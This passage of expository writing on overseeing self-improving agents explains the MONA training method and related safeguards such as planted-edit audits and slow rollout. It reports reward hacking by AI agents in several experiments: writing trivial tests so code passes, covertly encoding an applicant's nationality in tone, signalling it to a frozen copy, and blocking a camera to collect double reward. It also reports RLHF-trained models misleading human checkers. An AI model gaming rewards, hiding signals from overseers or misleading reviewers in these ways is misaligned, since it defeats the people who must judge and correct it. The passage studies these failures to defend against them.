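Language models can help read the changes. In the harness audit, GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the tampering edits planted among real changes and flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. Results were less encouraging when Shao and colleagues gave agents software projects with malicious code hidden inside. The best model refused to turn the projects into tools only 7.3% of the time, and an instruction to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69%.

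Slow release limits the damage from whatever review misses. A company might use a new routine on 1% of cases for a month before extending it. This gives delayed costs time to appear, such as refunds in the monthly accounts, and it reduces the number of routines the loop can try in a year. But a small trial can miss rare harm. If a routine causes a serious error once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of including no such error. A longer trial still won't reveal harm that nobody measures.

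The designer can also weaken selection by discarding routines that clearly fail instead of keeping only the best. By the same reasoning as for quantilizers, keeping a fraction $q$ of the candidates raises their average harm by a factor of at most $1/q$. Keeping the top ten of 30 can triple average harm in one round, while discarding only the worst fifth can raise it by at most 25%. Over ten rounds, increases of 25% could still compound to about nine times the initial level, even if the new candidates are no more harmful on average than the survivors they replace.

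### Approval based on foresight

All these methods still let results decide which routines survive. The alternative is to reward a proposal for how useful a reviewer expects it to be, before anyone sees the result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a training method on this principle, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase the sum of the current reward and all later ones,

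$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots$$

An agent can therefore learn to do something now because it makes a later reward easier to get, even if no human would notice the connection. MONA adjusts each action to increase only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a later exploit.

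In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them, as in workflows where an agent writes its own tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, the reward for the code did not affect how the model learned to write tests. The model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

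In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. Under MONA, the model performed about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

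The third experiment uses a small grid in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both for a double reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original data and adds a version in which simple trained classifiers supply the approval.

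| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails has little chance to cheat. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. With more training, the agent may do better, or it may start cheating. The exact approval also came from a policy already known to behave well, and a designer who had such a policy for a real job would have little need to train an agent.

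Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance where ordinary training would find good strategies that people can't foresee. AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems too weak and too limited in their uses to make it worthwhile. They recommended better monitoring first. Agents have since become much more capable, so that advice may no longer hold.

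The experiments involved training agents rather than revising repertoires, but the same rule could govern which routines are admitted. Reviewers would judge each proposed routine by reading it and predicting what it would do, and the model that writes the proposals would learn only from those judgements. It is hard to keep results from influencing the judgements. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and approval was based on a score of the copy's decision. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hidden discrimination returned. Similarly, a reviewer who notices that refund routines get high ratings may start to approve more of them, so that routines are again selected by their results. But reviewers who never see results can't correct their own mistakes.

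MONA also doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A routine approved as a whole counts as a single step, so reviewers need routines short enough to understand completely.

Above all, the agent still has an incentive to win approval, which it can do by making an action look better than it is. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect in models trained on human approval. The models were no more accurate after the training, but people with a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

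A company can measure how often its reviewers approve bad routines by planting known bad ones among the real proposals, as the harness audit did with its edits. If the rate is too high, the company can slow the loop or shorten the routines. The measured rate will probably be too low, though, because the planted routines use tricks that somebody has already thought of.
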